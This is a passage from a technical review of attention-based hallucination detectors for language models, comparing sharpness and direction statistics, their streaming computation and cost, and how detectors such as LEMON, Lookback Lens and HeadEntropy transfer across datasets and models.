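Six of the seven surviving statistics measure sharpness, and the other measures attention to a single token, usually a sink. A head's role already indicates something about direction, since an induction head that attends sharply is probably attending to something it could copy. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the view of Kim and colleagues that sharpness needs to be combined with direction.

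The feature selection is also weak evidence against the lookback ratio. Volodichev and colleagues selected features only once, on TRIVIA+ with the 4-billion-parameter reader, where the seven features scored 0.666 and word frequencies scored 0.658. They also averaged each feature across heads, whereas the probe of Chuang and colleagues gives every head its own weight. The lookback ratio measures the prompt's share of attention, which includes the weight on the first token, so keeping one of these features makes the other less necessary.

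The best number of heads on validation data was one for HaluBench with every reader, so all seven features described the same head. For RAGTruth, it was 16 or 32.

### Computing the statistics without storing the attention

A full attention map has one weight for each pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. The maps for a layer with 32 heads take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 64 times as much at 32,000. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention on graphics processors, avoids storing the map by going through the key tokens in blocks and keeping only running totals for each row.

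One of these totals is the largest score so far, $m$, and another is the normaliser $\ell$, the sum of the exponentials measured relative to that score. If a new block raises the maximum to $m'$, the program first rescales the old normaliser:

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in \text{block}} e^{s_j - m'}$$

The prompt's share of attention needs one more total, $A$, which follows the same rule but includes only prompt tokens. The "rained" row had scores of 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With blocks of two tokens, the totals develop as follows:

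| Tokens in the block | Maximum $m$ | Normaliser $\ell$ | Prompt total $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, had | 2 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| rain, It | 2 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| rained | 2 | 2.01 | 1.50 |

The token with the highest score contributes $e^{2-2} = 1$ to the normaliser, so its weight is $1/\ell$ = 1/2.01 = 0.50. This weight is the peak, so the program can compute the peak without keeping an extra total. The prefix ratio is $A/\ell$ = 1.50/2.01 = 0.75, and subtracting it from 1 gives the self ratio. If the last block had contained a score of 3, the program would have multiplied both old totals by $e^{2-3}$, or 0.37, before adding to them.

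Dividing a running total of squared exponentials by $\ell^2$ gives the sum of squared weights, which is 0.325 here. This sum determines the effective support and, together with the number of visible tokens, the standard deviation, so one pass can produce all four statistics that Kim and colleagues use. Computing entropy requires only a running total of the scores weighted by their exponentials.

Some detectors need the attention weight at a known position, such as a token's weight on itself or on the first token. The program can recalculate the score at that position afterwards and convert it into a weight with the saved normaliser.

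The sink score is harder to compute because it adds up the weights that one token receives from many rows. When the program reaches "Oslo" in the "rained" row, it can't yet divide by the row's normaliser, 2.01, which is available only after the last block. Normalisers differ between rows, so no single correction at the end can fix the total for "Oslo". The program has to store every score or calculate them all again. Volodichev and colleagues recalculate the scores, which takes nearly as long as another attention pass over the answer's rows.

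### What the extra computation costs

Volodichev and colleagues timed one run of Qwen3-8B over a text, with and without recording the statistics used by five published detectors, including Lookback Lens, RAUQ and SinkProbe. Recording them in every head added 16% to the run time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For Qwen3-0.6B, it added about 170% at 2,000 tokens and 6% at 35,000.

The percentage falls as the text gets longer because the program computes statistics only for the answer's rows, while the model has to process the whole text. Much of the added time on short texts is a fixed delay of about 50 to 60 milliseconds from the surrounding Python code. On inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, the statistics raised the total time for Qwen3-8B from 33 to 108 milliseconds, but the graphics processor's working time rose only from 13 to 18 milliseconds. Better software could remove most of this delay.

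The new program reduces added memory more than it reduces added time. For a text of 7,200 tokens with a 785-token answer, the conventional method added 2.1 gigabytes and 501 milliseconds, even though it handled one layer at a time. The new program added 23 megabytes and 53 milliseconds. The new program is more precise because the conventional method rounds the weights before adding them. The two methods rank heads almost identically, so existing results probably don't depend on that rounding.

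These percentages don't include running the reader itself. If another model wrote the answer, the reader still has to process the source and the answer. The software also needs a complete answer, so it can't yet flag a problem while the model is writing.

Limiting the statistics to the answer's rows doesn't change the lookback ratio, but it does change SinkProbe, which also averages over rows in the prompt. Volodichev and colleagues didn't test whether this makes SinkProbe more or less accurate.

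### From one kind of text to another

The probes in the earlier comparison were trained and tested on the same benchmark. In a separate experiment, Volodichev and colleagues adjusted published detectors on one of HaluBench's six sources and tested them on the others, which include medical articles, financial filings and general questions. Qwen3-8B processed all the answers.

The table shows their AUROC averaged over the six choices of source. INTRYGUE combines the uncertainty of the model's predictions with the strength of sinks in induction heads, and the detector in the row below it uses only sink strength. TOHA is the detector built on the graph measure MTopDiv.

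| Detector | Same source | Other five sources |
|---|---|---|
| RAUQ (no adjustment) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sinks in induction heads | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LLM-Check | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Lookback ratio, selected heads | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The detectors that transfer best have the least to adjust. RAUQ needs no labelled data, and INTRYGUE needs only a choice of how many induction heads to use. The lookback detector picks up to 10 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads using about 150 labelled answers, so it can easily pick heads that suit one source by chance. With heads picked on RAGTruth, it scored 0.88 on new RAGTruth answers, but with heads picked on CovidQA, it scored 0.31 on the same answers. This means it usually gave hallucinated answers lower scores than the others.

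This version averages the ratio over the selected heads instead of training a probe on all of them, so the result doesn't apply directly to Chuang and colleagues' detector. But the result agrees with the poor transfer that Matys and colleagues found when they retrained that detector on summaries and tested it on questions.

A detector can transfer well on average and still fail on particular sources. INTRYGUE scored 0.86 to 0.92 on HaluEval but only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, depending on the source used to adjust it. DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the correct answer may not appear in the passage, which could be why a signal from copying heads reverses. No detector exceeded 0.53 on FinanceBench. With 138 to 166 test answers per source, each score has a typical margin of error of 0.09, too small to explain the gap between INTRYGUE's scores on HaluEval and DROP.

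Two benchmarks can also disagree because they pose different tasks. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ in how they obtain answers, which failures they count, and whether they label words or whole answers. A detector can score lower on a new benchmark because of any of these differences or because of a weakness in the detector itself.

Attention features for speech recognition also transfer unevenly. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tests probes on parliamentary recordings from VoxPopuli and phone calls from CALLHOME. For one model, the best attention-based probe reached an F1 of 0.45 on the calls, below the 0.58 of simple probability measures. For another, Voxtral-3B, it remained competitive, and using fewer features improved transfer but slightly reduced performance on the original data. The probes' ranking of examples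 worsened less than their F1, so a new threshold might recover part of the loss.

### From one model to another

A probe with one weight per head can't transfer directly to a new model, because heads in the same position in different models are unrelated. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that the head-by-head correlation never exceeded 0.19 across 104 hallucinated words that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had both written.

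Their detector, LEMON, doesn't use the numbering of heads within a layer. That numbering is arbitrary, because reordering the heads along with the matching parts of the output matrix doesn't change the function the model computes. The order of layers does matter, but LEMON doesn't use a layer's absolute position either, because models differ in depth.

The version of LEMON that works better for hallucinations applies the same small network to every head and averages the results, so the order of the heads doesn't affect the score. HeadEntropy's untrained version also averages over heads, but LEMON learns what to compute for each head before averaging.

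LEMON's input keeps more of the attention map than a few statistics do. LEMON treats the text as a graph, with the prompt as one node and each run of eight answer tokens as another. Attention weights above 0.1 become links between the nodes, and LEMON passes information along these links from earlier text to later text. It also receives the probability that the model gave each token.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting hallucinations in RAGTruth's three tasks.

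| Detector | AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| Trained network with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Hidden states | 0.514 |

The probes on hidden states and lookback ratios perform close to chance. Pairing heads with similar average lookback ratios before probing helps, but much less than LEMON's approach does.

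The paper emphasises LEMON's lead of about 10 points over untrained token probabilities. Roughly half of that lead comes from training a network on the probabilities, since the network without attention already reaches 0.645. Adding attention gives another 5 points. That further gain is good evidence that attention contains information about errors that output probabilities lack, even in a model the detector wasn't trained on.

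LEMON was trained only on examples that included a source, but it also worked on two datasets of questions without one. Across 10 combinations of dataset and new model, its AUROC averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities, and it did worse than token probabilities only for Phi-4-mini. Each combination has at most 100 test examples, and a program labeled the examples in eight of the 10.

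Qwen2.5-32B labeled the RAGTruth answers for three of the six models in the main test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues audited 90 of these answers and found that Qwen2.5-32B often flagged supported statements, mainly in question answering and business overviews. LEMON scored 0.65 to 0.66 on these three models and 0.69 to 0.76 on the other three, so noisy labels may explain part of the gap.

Labelled examples from the new model remove much of LEMON's advantage. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained simple probes on 10 labelled answers, LEMON's features beat lookback ratios by 2.2 points, and with more answers the two were about equal. LEMON is therefore most useful for a new model whose errors nobody has labelled.

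LEMON scores text during generation, which added 6% to the time per token for Llama-2-13B, measured on a single example. It can also stop an answer before a likely error. On RAGTruth questions with the same model, withholding 10% of the text this way cut the share of hallucinated text by more than 43% and left 73% of the answers complete.

### Are richer summaries better?

LEMON's results suggest that simple statistics discard useful information. Topological methods, too, are designed to keep more of it, by describing how attention connects the tokens of a text. AlMarri also tested one such method on the sentence-acceptability task.

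The method defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the average of the two attention weights between them, so tokens that attend strongly to each other are close. It joins the closest tokens first and records the distance at each merger until all tokens are connected. Suppose the distances between three tokens are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The first two tokens merge at 0.3 and the third joins at 0.5, so the distance of 0.9 has no effect.

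AlMarri summarised these mergers with 10 numbers for each of BERT's 144 heads, or 1,440 features. The classifier based on simple averages used only four per head, which were the peak, the entropy, a token's weight on itself, and a measure of how one-sided the attention between tokens is. In the scores below, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar sources |
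|---|---|---|
| Topological features | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Four simple averages per head | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT itself | 0.599 | 0.545 |

The simple averages scored higher on both sets with fewer than half as many features. On unfamiliar sources, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.140 to 0.001, so it just includes zero. After AlMarri removed two sentences with inconsistent records, the interval narrowly excluded zero. Nobody can recalculate the scores of the two attention-based classifiers, because the released records contain neither their features nor their individual predictions.

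Two properties of the topological features could affect a detector. They reveal the length of the text, because dividing the sum of the merger distances by their mean gives the number of mergers, which is one less than the number of tokens. In the example, 0.8 divided by 0.4 gives two mergers, so the text has three tokens. They also lose the direction of attention. If "dog" gives "barks" a weight of 0.6 and receives 0.2 in return, the distance is the same as if the weights were reversed. A causal mask removes this ambiguity because one of the two weights is always zero, but the merger distances still don't show which tokens joined.

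This evidence comes from one topological method on one task, judging grammar, which differs from detecting errors. Alansari and Luqman describe a more elaborate method, HalluZig, which detects hallucinations by following how the attention graph changes from layer to layer. Such a method has to beat simple statistics from the same heads to show that the extra structure helps. TOHA, the only graph-based detector in the HaluBench transfer test, didn't beat the sink strength of induction heads on average. It was also the only detector there that needed the answer's full attention map.

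## Can sharpness alone say where attention is directed?

Sharpness alone can't show where a single row of attention is directed, because two rows can have the same peak, standard deviation and entropy even if they attend to entirely different tokens. But detectors use hundreds of heads, and if a head nearly always attends to the same kind of token, its sharpness may also indicate direction. Kim and colleagues compared their four statistics and concluded that sharpness has little value without direction, but several other results, including some of their own, favour sharpness.

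### Shuffling the weights

The peak, the standard deviation and the entropies are symmetric functions of the weights, which means that the order of the weights doesn't affect them. The largest of five numbers is the same in any order. The other measures add up one term per token, and each term depends only on that token's weight and the number of visible tokens. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the $n$ visible tokens, every sharpness statistic $f$ satisfies

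$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = f(p_{\pi(1)}, \dots, p_{\pi(n)})$$

The same value of $f$ therefore fits every arrangement of the weights, so it can't identify the token with the largest one.

Combining several sharpness statistics doesn't show where attention is directed. All of them can be computed from a list of the weights sorted by size, and that list doesn't include which token had which weight. For example, there are 120 ways to assign five different weights to five tokens, and they all produce the same sorted list.

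Suppose an agent can see five tokens: the start marker, a piece of correct evidence, a faulty tool result and two tokens of its own current turn. A head puts 0.80 of its attention on one of them and 0.05 on each of the others. The mean weight is 0.20, so one weight lies 0.60 above the mean and four lie 0.15 below it, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2 + 4 \times 0.15^2}{5}} = 0.30$$

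The large weight contributes 0.18 nats to the Shannon entropy and the four small ones contribute 0.60, for a total of 0.78. The table shows what changes when the large weight moves.

| Token with the weight of 0.80 | Peak | Standard deviation | Entropy | Prefix ratio | Self ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Correct evidence | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
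| Faulty tool result | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Either of the agent's own tokens | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The two ratios separate the last case from the other three, which none of the sharpness statistics can do. But they can't distinguish between attention to correct evidence, to a faulty tool result, and to a start marker that may contribute almost nothing to the head's output. The lookback ratio can't either, since it is 0.86 in all three of those cases and 0.11 in the last.

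Adding up the attention on each tool result separately would show which result the head attended to, but not which result was faulty. If the correct and the faulty result swapped places and the head still attended to the same position, the sums would be identical. Whether a result is correct depends on its content, which a probe can assess only indirectly, from patterns that accompanied errors in its training data.

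### What sharpness does rule out

Sharpness still limits the possible values of the prefix ratio. If the peak $M$ is above 0.5, the ratio is at least $M$ when the prefix contains the token with that weight and at most $1-M$ when it doesn't. With a peak of 0.80, the ratio must be at least 0.80 or at most 0.20, and the values in the example are 0.90 and 0.15. A head that attends evenly to all five tokens must have a prefix ratio of 0.60, because three of them are in the prefix. For a very sharp head, the peak therefore determines most of the prefix ratio except which side of the boundary the attention is on, which may be the most important part for an agent.

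The prefix ratio doesn't determine sharpness either. Weights of 0.30 on each of the three prefix tokens and 0.05 on each of the other two also give a ratio of 0.90, but the peak is only 0.30.

In a real model, measures of sharpness and measures of where attention goes may still be correlated, because an idle head that puts most of its attention on the start marker has both a high peak and a high prefix ratio. If errors coincide with changes in the number of idle heads, a probe could detect them from either statistic, so a good score for one doesn't show that it matters in itself.

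### One statistic at a time

Kim and colleagues tested the four statistics with an ablation, which removes parts of a detector to see what each contributes. They retrained the second stage of PAIR, which corrects a score from hidden states, on all 15 possible combinations of the statistics. Each statistic is computed for every head, so even "spread only" uses 784 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the AUROC. The ranges follow from the paper's statements about which statistics were best and worst.

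| Attention statistics in the second stage | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 0.885 | 0.749 |
| Peak only | 0.908 | 0.749 to 0.822 |
| Either ratio only | 0.903 to 0.908 | 0.822 |
| All four | 0.910 | 0.824 |

On ToolBench, either ratio beat spread by 0.073, and adding the other three statistics to a ratio gained only 0.002. Kim and colleagues conclude that sharpness carries little information about correctness unless the detector also uses where the attention goes. They argue that a turn that repairs an error and a turn that continues it can have equally sharp attention but differ in whether that attention reaches context that matters for the task.

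The gap on ToolBench is probably real, because it is more than twice the standard error of a single score (roughly 0.03 for 200 turns) and all the versions were tested on the same turns. The GTA test has only 46 runs, so the 0.023 gap between spread and peak could easily be due to chance, as could the smaller gap between peak and the ratios.

Even taken at face value, the results are about spread more than about sharpness. The peak is just as insensitive to shuffling as the standard deviation, yet it had the highest score of any single statistic on GTA. Spread may be weak because, unlike the peak, it shrinks as the history gets longer even if a head stays equally focused. Some of the apparent failure of sharpness could therefore come from mixing short and long histories. Repeating the ablation with effective support in place of the standard deviation would show how much.

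### What the hidden states contribute

The formula for PAIR's second stage includes the hidden-state score as well as the attention statistics, and the description of the ablation doesn't mention removing that score. The "spread only" variant may therefore still use it.

If the score stayed in, the right comparison is with a detector that uses hidden states alone. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.765 on ToolBench and 0.897 on GTA for a probe on the last token's hidden state. The detector with spread scored slightly lower on both, so spread may have added nothing. A ratio raised the score by 0.057 on ToolBench, and the peak raised it by 0.011 on GTA. (These differences are approximate, because the two kinds of detector may not have had the same training data.)

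If the score was removed, spread alone reached 0.749 on ToolBench, far above chance and slightly above the 0.730 of Lookback Lens, a detector that uses only the direction of attention. It would then be wrong to conclude that sharpness carries little information.

The first reading is more likely. A probe with all four statistics from every layer, but no hidden states, scored only 0.777 on ToolBench, so one ratio probably would not reach 0.822 without hidden states.

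On that reading, the ablation measures how much each statistic adds to hidden states, which is useful for building a detector, but not how informative the statistic is by itself. Hidden states might already contain most of the information that spread carries about a turn, such as how uncertain the model was. Spread could then add nothing to PAIR and still be informative in a detector that uses only attention. Training the second stage on each statistic without the hidden-state score would test whether the statistic is uninformative or only redundant with hidden states.

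The ablation doesn't test the proposed explanation. It gives one score per benchmark and doesn't separate repair turns from other correct turns, so it can't show whether attention is equally sharp in repairs and continued errors. Comparing each head's average peak in those two kinds of turn would give a first answer.

### Comparisons that favour sharpness

HeadEntropy and Lookback Lens can be used to compare the two kinds of information. Ostmeier and colleagues describe HeadEntropy as using the spread of attention rather than its location, while Lookback Lens uses only how attention divides between the context and the text the model has generated. The table compares their AUROC in two studies.

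| Study and test | HeadEntropy | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GTA | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| Kim and colleagues, ToolBench | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| Ostmeier and colleagues, average over heads, no training | 0.736 | 0.586 |
| Ostmeier and colleagues, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.867 | 0.818 |

HeadEntropy is ahead in every row, including on ToolBench, where the ablation favours direction. The difference on GTA is too small to mean much.

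The large gap in the third row exaggerates the advantage of sharpness. On the mathematics dataset MATH, the untrained lookback ratio scored 0.376, so wrong answers tended to have the higher ratio, the opposite of the pattern the detector relies on. Without MATH, the averages are 0.700 for HeadEntropy and 0.639 for the lookback ratio, and the gap falls from 0.150 to 0.061. Averaging over all heads may also work especially badly for the lookback ratio. In Chuang and colleagues' original detector, heads with negative weights were almost as informative as heads with positive ones, and a plain average lets the two groups cancel out.

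The last row is better evidence. The two probes used the same models, datasets and type of classifier, and each took one number per head and no hidden-state score. The main difference was therefore the statistic, and the sharpness probe scored 0.05 higher. This lead isn't universal either, since on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B a trained lookback probe scored 0.883 and HeadEntropy scored 0.879.

The tasks also matter, since trivia questions come without a source. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model had a source, and classifiers that used the share of attention on earlier tokens were clearly more accurate than those that used entropy. However, that share isn't the same as the prefix ratio.

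HeadEntropy and the lookback ratio worked about equally well as rewards for training agents. Kim and colleagues obtained success scores of 0.199 on GTA and 0.387 on ToolBench with HeadEntropy, and 0.181 and 0.393 with the lookback ratio. Results varied between random seeds by 0.03 to 0.05, more than either difference between the detectors. When they trained the reward models on GTA and applied them to HotpotQA, both detectors ranked near the top, behind PAIR and ahead of the probes that used only hidden states. These results are a little surprising if sharpness depends on direction to be useful, since HeadEntropy doesn't measure direction.

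The feature selection by Volodichev and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For heads that copy text, it kept six sharpness features and dropped the lookback ratio.

### Heads with a fixed target

Sharpness may work in some of these tests and not in others because some heads have more predictable targets. If a head's role determines which token it attends to, the direction is largely known in advance, and sharpness shows how strongly the head is acting. If the target varies from row to row, the same sharpness can accompany very different behaviour, so a detector also needs information about direction. None of the three studies was designed to test this hypothesis.

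The shuffling argument is compatible with the hypothesis. It covers all possible arrangements of the weights, but a trained model doesn't produce them all equally often. Suppose a head attends to dates in the source in 95% of the rows where its peak is above 0.5. A peak of 0.80 in this head is good evidence of attention to a date, although the same peak in an unknown head wouldn't establish that. A logistic regression can use this relationship because it gives each head its own coefficient.

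The copying heads of Volodichev and colleagues come close to this case. Their target is known, at least in repeated text, because they were chosen for attending to it. But in the benchmark texts, the selected heads typically attended most to the first token. A copying head thus has two common targets, the text it could copy and the first token, which it can attend to when it is not copying.

The peak and the prefix ratio can both be high whether a head attends to the start marker or to the evidence, but the weight on the first token differs. In the five-token example, this weight is 0.80 when the head attends to the start marker and 0.05 when it attends to the evidence, although the peak and the prefix ratio are the same. This may be why the selection kept the weight on the first token along with the six sharpness features, and dropped the lookback ratio. For these heads, the weight on one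 well-chosen token could be a better indicator of direction than the total weight on the prompt. But this was a single selection, so the match with the hypothesis could be a coincidence.

Sharpness can reveal errors only if a head's target stays the same while the strength of its attention varies, and that strength differs between right and wrong outputs. A fixed target alone isn't sufficient. Voita and colleagues found heads in translation models that attend to the neighbouring word, and these heads had an average peak above 0.8 throughout. If a head is always equally sharp, its sharpness provides no information about errors.

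An agent's history is a harder case for such heads, because it may contain one price in a correct tool result and a different price in a faulty one. A copying head performs the same role whichever price it copies, and can be equally sharp, so neither its role nor its sharpness shows whether it copied the right one. This would fit the weakness of spread on ToolBench, and the explanation that Kim and colleagues give. It wouldn't explain the success of the prefix ratio, because both prices are in the prefix. The ratio's signal would have to come from other heads, such as those that switch between the history and the current turn.

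Two further results don't fit the hypothesis well. HeadEntropy outperformed Lookback Lens on ToolBench, where targets should vary. Ostmeier and colleagues also found that the highest-entropy heads in OLMo-2-1B contributed most to the trained probe's predictions. On average, these heads attend broadly rather than focusing on one target. They could still be sharp at a few important tokens, but we can't tell from averages over an answer.

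### How to test the hypothesis

A direct test would first measure how fixed each head's target is, without using labels of right and wrong. Researchers could divide agent histories into groups of tokens: the start marker, the task description, each tool result, the agent's earlier turns and the current turn. For every sharp row, meaning one with a peak above 0.5, they would record which group contains the peak. Previous-token heads and copying heads need their own categories, because their target depends on a relation between tokens and can fall anywhere in the text. A head would count as having a fixed target if 90% of its sharp rows fall in the same category, and as variable if no category exceeds 50%.

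The next step is to train two probes on each set of heads, using the same number of heads from both sets. One probe gets each head's effective support, and the other also gets the share of attention on each group. Both get the lengths of the history and the current turn, so that neither statistic can help just by tracking length, and neither probe gets hidden states. If the hypothesis is right, adding the shares should help much more for variable heads than for fixed ones. Equal gains for both sets would count against it, as would finding that the probe without the shares does no better on fixed heads than on variable ones.

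This comparison needs more data than the existing tests contain. With 200 turns, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.03, as large as many of the differences between detectors. Reducing it to 0.01 takes around 2,000 turns. GTA has only 229 tasks, but Kim and colleagues drew their 1,000 ToolBench runs from a release of 48,454, so most of the effort would go into labelling the turns.

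A second experiment could test the claim about repairs and continued errors. Researchers would give an agent a history with two conflicting tool results, one correct and one faulty, and alternate their order. They would then sort the agent's next turns by which result it used and compare the heads' attention between the two groups. If the peaks are similar in both groups but the share of attention on each result differs, sharpness alone is not enough to detect this kind of error. The prefix ratio should fail as well, because both results are part of the prefix. If the peaks differ, sharpness can help detect the error without any information about direction.
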